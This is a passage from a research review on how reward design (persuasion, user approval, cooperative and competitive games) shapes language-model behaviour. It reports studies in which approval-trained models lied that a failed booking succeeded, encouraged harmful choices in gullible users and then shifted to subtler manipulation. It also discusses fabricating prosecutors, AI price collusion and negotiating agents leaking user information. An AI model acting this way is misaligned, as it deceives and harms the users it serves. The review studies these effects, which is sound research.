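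Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutors to recognise fabrications, as a second task alongside persuasion, but this was much less useful. The practice material included real evidence with one detail changed, so that a model could not simply learn that fabricated claims were shorter. The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet they used about as many forbidden strategies as before. Penalties, by contrast, reduced misconduct without clearly improving detection.

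The capability to recognise false claims is different from the disposition to avoid making them. If the reward depends only on the juror's belief, a prosecutor model that can recognise a false claim still gets more reward by making it.

### Why approval looks cooperative

Few developers set out to reward persuasion, but many want their models to please users. A thumbs-up button looks like a cooperative objective, because people tend to be satisfied when they get what they need. However, it records how useful an answer seems at the moment of rating:

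approval = benefit to the user + error in the user's judgement

If users accurately judge how much a response helps them, approval works as a cooperative reward. If they don't, a model can also earn approval by making them overestimate its help. Suppose sound advice is worth 3 to a user, who rates it 3, while flattery is worth 1 but the user rates it 5. A cooperative objective would favour the advice, but training on approval would favour the flattery. Approval then acts as a persuasion reward, given for convincing the user that the model has been helpful.

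In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to show that training on approval can teach a model to lie. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on conversations that had earned a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to disapprove when the model reported the error, so it learnt to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The lie would have earned a thumbs down if users had rated the conversation after arriving at the airport.

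Another setting involved users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learnt to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify these users because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The results also held when the descriptions of the two groups differed in other ways.

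That is the most direct evidence that one reward can teach a model both to read people and to mislead them. The reading was fairly simple, since the model had to recognise a type of person from a description, not follow what anyone believed as a conversation went on. But it earned the model approval from both groups, which it could not have got by giving everyone honest advice or by encouraging everyone.

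Behaviour like this is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training improved some models' scores but did little to reduce the harm. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success. Instead, it tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The hidden players in He and colleagues' games had similarly moved from false statements to tactics that were harder to disprove.

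Wei and colleagues' penalties worked better than this filter, possibly because their prosecutors could also win with honest arguments, while the booking assistant had no honest way to please its users once the tool had failed. If that is the reason, removing bad examples is unlikely to be enough when users disapprove of honest answers, and the developer would have to change how users' ratings count.

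No real users took part in the experiment, and Williams and colleagues designed the settings to reward manipulation. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They also cite Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions. Paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about them as individuals.

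### Rewarding each change in a listener's beliefs

A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which of a model's remarks worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore measured a simulated listener's attitude after every turn. The listener had a hidden reason for resisting. For example, a doctor might resist a hospital manager's plan to replace a protocol because the doctor had spent years developing it.

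After each turn, the researchers put three questions to a temporary copy of the listener. They asked whether the persuader understood what worried it, whether the persuader was convincing, and whether it now felt more open to the proposal. They subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" for each question and averaged the results to get a belief score, *B*, between −1 and 1. The persuader never saw the answers. Its reward for turn *t* was:

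reward = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2

For instance, a remark that moved the listener from −0.6 to 0.2 earned 0.4. The persuader also received a final reward, ranging from 3 for full acceptance to −3 for refusal. Another model adjusted this final reward based on its rating of the strategy's quality.

After this training, a persuader with 4 billion parameters won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios. A persuader trained with only the final reward and the judge's adjustment did so in 35.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, without special training, did so in 25.8%. Using the turn-by-turn reward alone made listeners more receptive, but only 19.2% fully accepted, because it did less to encourage the persuader to ask for a decision.

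The persuader is rewarded for changing the listener's beliefs, not for predicting them, but the listener's reasons for resisting are hidden, so finding out what the listener thinks can help it persuade. After training, it asked about the listener's concerns in roughly 80% of its opening remarks and later proposed detailed plans. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as emergent, but every persuader's instructions were to ask about concerns before arguing, and the judge rewarded it for doing so. The version trained without turn-by-turn rewards had the same instructions and judge but a lower acceptance rate, which shows that those rewards did improve persuasion. They may have taught the model to understand its listeners better, or only to say what made them feel understood. A stricter test would compare how well the persuader can state the listener's hidden concern before and after training.

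The persuader had trained with only one language model as its listener, but it also persuaded listeners played by other models, contrary to what the narrow Machiavellian account predicted. It won full acceptance from 75% of listeners played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 52% for the familiar model on the same scenarios. With each of them, it did better than the three untrained persuaders in the comparison. Varied training may explain this, because the model it trained with had played hundreds of different characters, with instructions to resist pressure and repeated arguments.

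The reward did not depend on whether the persuader's figures and promises were true, and the researchers did not test the persuader on people. Its listeners could hold a bad argument against it only until the conversation ended, and the simulated audiences, jurors and users in the other experiments also started each conversation with no memory of earlier lies. The evolutionary accounts predict that persuasion training will produce more honest models when listeners remember who misled them, but this is still untested. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model with the same reward, one with listeners that forget and one with listeners that keep a record of the model's false claims.

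## What cooperative objectives teach AI systems and where they fail

Most chatbots have already been trained on something like a cooperative objective, because instruction tuning, and the training on ratings that usually follows it, favour answers that give users what they want. In 2023 Max van Duijn and colleagues compared this with the pressure on people in conversation, who have to keep track of each other's perspective or risk exclusion. Van Duijn and colleagues proposed that tuning improves a model's grasp of other perspectives in the same way, so tuned models should do better on tests of theory of mind. Moll and Tomasello make a similar claim about children.

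### Instruction tuning and false beliefs

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested the proposal on 17 open models from six families. Some were only pretrained, some were also instruction-tuned, and some were further trained in step-by-step reasoning.

The 192 test items came from 12 stories like Maxi's, each in 16 versions. In half the versions, the main character sees someone move the object and so has a true belief about where it is, while in the other half the character is away and has a false belief. The last sentence began either "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the", and the researchers checked which of the two places the model gave a higher probability as the ending. The versions also differed in the order in which the story mentioned the places.

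Overall, compared with pretraining alone, instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, and reasoning training by about 2.1. But the scores depended heavily on the word "thinks". The table shows this using the share of correct answers from the OLMo 2 model family at the end of pretraining. OLMo 2's training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that it didn't contain the test items.

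| Belief and last sentence | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model almost always answered correctly when the character had a false belief and the question used "thinks", but it usually named the wrong place when the character had watched the move. A researcher who ran only the first test would have credited it with near-perfect theory of mind.

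Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to ordinary usage. People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether Bo went, or know that Bo did not. If they know that Bo went, they say "Alex knows". A model that has learned this pattern tends to complete a sentence containing "thinks" with the place where the object isn't. To test the explanation, the researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two kinds of sentence. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it processed a story improved its answers about false beliefs when the sentence lacked "thinks", and subtracting it improved answers about true beliefs when the sentence contained the word.

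Instruction tuning partly fixed one side of this weakness, since tuned models did better on false beliefs without the help of the word "thinks". Reasoning training made the same weakness worse and also lowered scores on true beliefs. The method may be unfair to reasoning models, because it compares the probabilities of two words without letting the model write out its reasoning first.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore give van Duijn's proposal only qualified support, although van Duijn is one of them. Their comparison also can't isolate the effect of cooperation, because instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions and follow a format as well as to serve a user, and any of these could help on a test made of questions.

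### Whether tuned models cooperate more

A model that is better at understanding other perspectives is not necessarily more willing to cooperate. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to cooperate in seven families of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared three versions of each: one with only pretraining, one then trained to imitate good answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games.

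In one game, each of three players can pay 1 to give 1.2 to each of the others. If everyone gives, each receives 2.4 and pays 1, which leaves 1.4. A player who gives nothing while the others give keeps 2.4. When the players could see the last 40 rounds, pretrained models gave 54% of the time. Models that had learnt to imitate good answers gave 16% of the time, and those that had also trained on preferences or rewards gave 12%.

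Tuned models also cooperated less on average in the other five two-action games. The gap was small in a game resembling the stag hunt, where a project succeeds only if enough players join and nobody can profit from others' work by staying out. When this game's rewards were highest, the pretrained models joined 87% of the time and the two tuned versions joined 81% and 85% of the time.

Although this looks like pressure against cooperation, the pretrained models may not have been cooperating in any meaningful sense. In the giving game, they gave between 53% and 54% of the time, close to chance, whether a gift was worth 2.4 times what the giver gave up or only 1.1 times. Tuning may have made the models respond to their own payoffs, which had little effect on their choices before. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained models chose the cooperative action far more than half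 the time in some other games.

The result is less surprising given what tuning rewards. Users give good ratings to helpful answers, and those ratings don't depend on how well a third player does in a game. Van Duijn's analogy seems to hold better for understanding a partner than for giving something up for that partner.

### Hanabi compared with poker

Developers can also reward cooperation directly. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They trained another copy on all three games. Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team can play its cards in the right order. Each card played correctly earned both players 1 point.

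The researchers then put the models into two existing systems in which several AI agents answer mathematics and science questions. In one, the agents debate and attack one another's answers, and in the other they work on the answer together. The table gives average scores across seven sets of questions.

| Training | Working alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 72.5% | 79.1% |
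| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Hanabi | 62.1% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| All three | 62.8% | 76.0% | 82.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debates and cooperative training in joint work. The debating scores fit this, but the joint-work scores do not, because the model trained on poker, a competitive game, did as well as the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game. The Hanabi model's lead over the tic-tac-toe model came entirely from two short mathematics tests, where it got the equivalent of two more questions right on each. It did no better on the other five test sets.

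Results within the games support the same conclusion. On a harder version of Hanabi, the Hanabi model scored 33.9 out of 100 and the two models trained on contests scored about 29.5. The contest models came fairly close, although the cooperative account predicted that contests would leave a model poor at working with a partner. Some of their skill at cooperating may have been present before training, and every model played with a copy of itself, which is an unusually predictable partner.

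The models' written reasoning hints at something closer to shared intentionality. When a partner pointed out its only red card, the Hanabi model wrote that the partner might want it to play that card. Later, on a physics problem, it wrote that its partner had left the usual closing word off an answer, and it interpreted this as a sign of doubt. Infants similarly interpret an adult's pointing based on what the two of them are doing together. But these are selected examples, and there is no count of how often an untrained model reasons like this.

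*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) tests more directly what a cooperative reward should measure. Its method scores the individual statements and requests that teammates make to one another, along with the choices and calculations in their private answers. A comparison method used the same procedure but rewarded only the team's final result. Scoring individual contributions worked better on all seven unfamiliar collaborative tasks with the largest model, and on six of the seven with each of two smaller models.

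A joint result is a weak training signal, like a win in a hidden-role game, because a partner's mistake can cancel out a useful contribution. In Tomasello's theory, the urge to inform others comes from having a shared goal, but these models learned less from a shared goal than from a reward for informing.

Correct answers and game scores measure how well a team performs, but not whether cooperative training makes a model more honest with a user or more willing to help when it gets no reward for helping. The lying tests that He and colleagues gave their game-trained models would work just as well on the Hanabi model.

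### What carries over from one game to another

Hanabi and poker differ in much more than their players' motives, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, kept the motive the same and varied the task. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation, including dividing camping supplies, haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing a job contract and arranging a meeting, then tested each version on all six.

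Every task rewarded the model only for its own side's result. In haggling, for instance, the model's reward was the share of the bargaining range it captured. If the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller asks for $200, a price of $140 gives the buyer 0.6 and the seller 0.4.

Training on one game improved performance on games with a similar structure, and training on one broad negotiation over several issues improved performance on nearly all the other tasks. Training on tasks with an unusual structure did not improve performance on any others. Motives did not differ, so they cannot explain this pattern.

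*Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) reports a similar result for much simpler games. It trained 49 small models separately on each of 15 games, then tested them on the others. The pairing of training game and test game explained 77.1% of the variation in how well the training carried over, while the choice of model explained only 2.8%. How random a game's ideal play is and how much its best move depends on what the opponent does both helped predict how well training carried over, even for games held out of the analysis.

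A contest and a cooperative game can share features such as turn-by-turn planning, which Yuan and colleagues suggest is why tic-tac-toe helped with Hanabi. So if a skill transfers from contests to teamwork, that is only weak evidence for the Machiavellian account, and if it fails to transfer, that is only weak evidence for the cooperative one. A fair test would need two games with the same moves and information, but with opposed payoffs in one and shared payoffs in the other.

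Hua and colleagues also looked at which part of mind-reading helps in a negotiation. They trained models to infer what the other side wants, choose a move and then predict the reply. Learning this whole sequence worked better than learning the moves alone. But only skill at predicting the reply, not at inferring what the other side wanted, was associated with better deals.

### Practice with different partners

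Most training gives a model a single partner, whereas Tomasello's foragers had several. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) studied the usual way of training models to deal with people, in which one language model simulates all the users. The simulator tends to behave much the same way each time, so the model in training learns narrow strategies that exploit the simulator's habits, and does poorly with other simulated users and with real ones.

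Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained at poker against a fixed expert played the game almost as well as the self-play model, but scored zero in all five other games, including both versions of Hanabi.

According to VentureBeat, Google researchers found that agents learnt to cooperate when they trained against a diverse pool of others. The agents did better when they weren't told whom they were facing, because they had to find out by trial and error. The researchers used standard methods in which each agent learns separately, so training with a varied population may achieve some of what developers hope to get from a joint reward.

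This supports the cooperative account's prediction about varied partners, though it doesn't establish how much variety a model needs. One language model playing many characters seems to have been enough for the persuader that Liu, Shen and colleagues trained.

### Whether cooperative behaviour shows a cooperative disposition

Players in Hanabi have no reason to betray each other. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects to calling training on games like this cooperative, because agents that share one objective only have to learn coordination, and "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays." The paper recommends training in mixed-motive games where reputations last, because agents that start afresh in every episode face no consequences for what they did in the previous one.

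Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested finished models in games where players do gain by defecting. In the experiment, 25 models from seven developers made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. The models were similar in skill. For example, their scores for coordinating with another player all fell between 0.62 and 0.85. But their cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once.

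A high cooperation rate can come from different policies, and the last round of a repeated game helps to tell them apart. Suppose two players know they will play ten rounds. In the tenth, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, and nobody can retaliate. If both expect defection in the tenth round, cooperating in the ninth can't secure later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People rarely follow this logic all the way back to the first round, but only about 10% to 20% still cooperate in the last.

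Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round through the ninth, and its written reasoning in those rounds often mentioned trust and reputation. It never cooperated in the tenth round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated close to 100% of the time in the first round and 57% of the time in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

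Gemini's behaviour fits the view that only incentives matter, since its cooperation lasted exactly as long as the threat of punishment. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but adds that Claude may not have worked backwards from the last round. A researcher could separate these explanations by first asking the model which action would earn it more in the final round, and then letting it choose.

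Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry over to bargaining. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time in that game did not demand less than other models when they bargained over how to split a sum.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Affonso attributes the differences between developers to how each company trains its models. But the study compares finished products, and two companies' models differ in the text they learnt from, the answers they imitated, the people who rated them and the rewards they received. Any one or several of these could be responsible, and companies publish few of the details.

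Comparing models from a single company doesn't solve the problem, because companies change many things between releases. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 was at 48%. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over about the same period. To find the cause, researchers would have to start from one pretrained model and change one part of its training at a time. CoopShift comes closer because it follows the same models from one training stage to the next, but each stage mixes many kinds of examples and rewards.

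### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Affonso's models chose between options labeled with arbitrary letters, such as J and F, which is an important precaution. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, then replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and presented the game as a neutral task.

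| Model | Cooperation with the usual words | Cooperation with "Circle" and "Square" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 72% |

The three larger models cooperated all or nearly all of the time as long as the options kept their usual names, even without the name of the game or with different payoffs. The smallest model defected when it could recognise the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated much more often once the name was gone, so none of the four was simply weighing up the payoffs.

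Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also randomly generated 48 games with neutral labels, six of which were social dilemmas. In those six, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also weakened the effect of the wording. When prompted this way, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, even with the usual labels.

In the smallest model, the researchers could follow the decision through the network's 32 layers. The model leaned towards defecting through the first three-quarters of the layers, then swung strongly towards cooperating, and swung back in the final layer. By changing one value in one layer, the researchers could move its choice smoothly from certain defection to a 92.5% probability of cooperation. The late swing did not appear when the options had neutral names.

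The swing towards cooperation was present before instruction tuning, which only changed its strength. It therefore probably comes from human writing, in which "cooperate" is nearly always the approved choice. A company that measured its model's cooperation with the standard wording might mistake the model's response to that word for a result of its own training.

These four models are old, and stronger ones may depend less on wording. But the result sets a minimum standard for any claim about a model's disposition, which is that the behaviour should persist when the labels change and respond sensibly when the payoffs change.

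### Cooperation at a customer's expense

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma benefits the players, but it can harm people outside the game. Suppose two AI sellers each pay $100 for a bicycle, and ten customers buy from whichever is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices are the same. If both charge $150, each sells five bicycles and earns $250. If one drops its price to $140, it sells all ten and earns $400, until the other responds. For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping the price high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Customers benefit from the defection because they pay less.

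The sellers can end up at $150 without a joint objective. Affonso cites experiments in which pricing programs learnt to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates each action's long-run reward. If a program learns that cutting its price today leads to low prices tomorrow, it can estimate a higher long-run reward for leaving its price alone.

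A joint reward would make collusion even easier. Together the sellers earn $500 at the high price and $400 after one undercuts the other, so two programs trained on the sum of their profits would gain nothing from a price cut. Whatever made Claude Opus 4.6 keep cooperating in the tenth round would also make it stick to a price-fixing agreement, unless it considered the customers.

A model can also cooperate with the wrong person. When an AI agent bargains for a user, the seller is both its conversation partner and its opponent. Hua and colleagues found that leading models routinely gave up contested positions after limited resistance, and they warn that a friendly assistant may reveal its user's private information unprompted. They blame habits that make a good assistant, such as openness and eagerness to agree. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because their study does not compare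 tuned models with pretrained ones.

Rewarding the small model for its own side's result made it a much tougher negotiator. As a buyer, it opened with an offer below its target price in 78% of cases, up from 3%. Its average result across the six tasks rose from 0.39 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Users would presumably welcome this, but in haggling, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller, and the reward did not depend on how the model got the better price.

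### Loyalty to one's own team

Tomasello thinks competition between groups helped extend cooperation from pairs of foragers to whole communities. According to a related theory, called super-additive cooperation, rivalry between groups and repeated meetings reliably sustain cooperation only when combined, and then mainly within each group.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tried this on three open models with about 14 billion parameters. Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with neutral labels, in three kinds of tournament. In the first, each copy played every other copy and tried to get the highest individual score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other and tried to get the highest team score. In the third, the copies stayed in teams, but each played every other copy and pursued both goals.

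| Share of moves that were cooperative | Repeated meetings only | Team rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when the tournament combined both features, as the theory predicts. But only the combined tournament included matches between teammates, and Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated noticeably more with teammates than with opponents. Much of the increase therefore comes from those matches.

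The agents' instructions could have produced this loyalty by themselves, without any fondness for teammates. Two cooperating teammates earn 3 points each, for a team total of 6. If one defects, the team gets 5, and if both do, it gets 2. Against an outsider, defecting earns the team 5 points instead of 3 if the outsider cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the outsider defects. In any single round, an agent that wants the highest team score should therefore cooperate with its own side and defect against the other.

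Tonini and Galke stress that agents also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they did not know who their opponent was. Phi-4's first-round cooperation rate rose from 29% to 43%. This could reflect a more general tendency to cooperate, but an unknown player in the combined tournament had a two-in-five chance of being a teammate, which is reason enough to cooperate at first. The third model, Cogito, treated the teams similarly, and it also did worst on questions about how the game worked.

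These models received no training during the tournaments, so the experiment shows how a team goal changes behaviour, but not whether the change would outlast the goal. Dafoe and colleagues suggest training AI agents through rivalry between groups, and the experiment does illustrate the risk that such agents would cooperate mainly with their own side.

### Repetition, reputation and contracts

People don't rely on good character alone to keep one another cooperating, and AI agents may not have to either. According to Liu and colleagues, CoopEval (Tewolde et al., 2026) evaluates mechanisms such as repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Each mechanism changes what a selfish player would choose.

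A contract is the simplest case to work out. In Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0. Suppose both players sign an agreement that a defector pays the other 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 for defecting too. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The difficulty is that somebody has to notice the defection and enforce the payment.

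Repetition encourages cooperation because a player who betrays the others risks losing their cooperation later. In CoopShift's giving game, the models are told that there is a 99% chance of another round, so a player should always expect about 99 more. If the others stop giving for good after a betrayal, a player who keeps the money once gains 1 and then loses 1.4 in each later round, for a total loss of about 139. Even a selfish player who expects this reaction should keep giving, but the tuned models gave at most 16% of the time.

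The prospect of future rounds did affect play in some games. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed models the same records of past play and told them either that the round was the last or that another would very probably follow. Expecting more rounds raised restraint by 15 percentage points in a game about sharing a limited resource, but barely changed contributions to a common pool. Among the larger models, Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest case of cooperation that depends on possible retaliation.

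Punishment can also destroy cooperation. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired the small Llama model, which nearly always defected, with any of the three larger ones, both players ended up defecting almost all the time. The larger models had cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with one another. Refusing to cooperate with a defector is sensible, but the larger models could not switch to a better partner, so retaliating only locked both players into the worst outcome.

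Reputation depends on memory, but more memory made the small tuned models less cooperative. In CoopShift, extending the visible record from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points in those trained to imitate good answers, and 11 points in those also trained on preferences or rewards. A longer record keeps old betrayals visible. Liu and colleagues, who call the decline the memory curse, suggest that one player stops cooperating after a betrayal, its partner responds by stopping too, and neither readily starts again.

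Models that met new partners might use such a record better, because they could choose whom to trust instead of continuing to retaliate against the only player available. In CoopShift, every model had the same partners for all 200 rounds.
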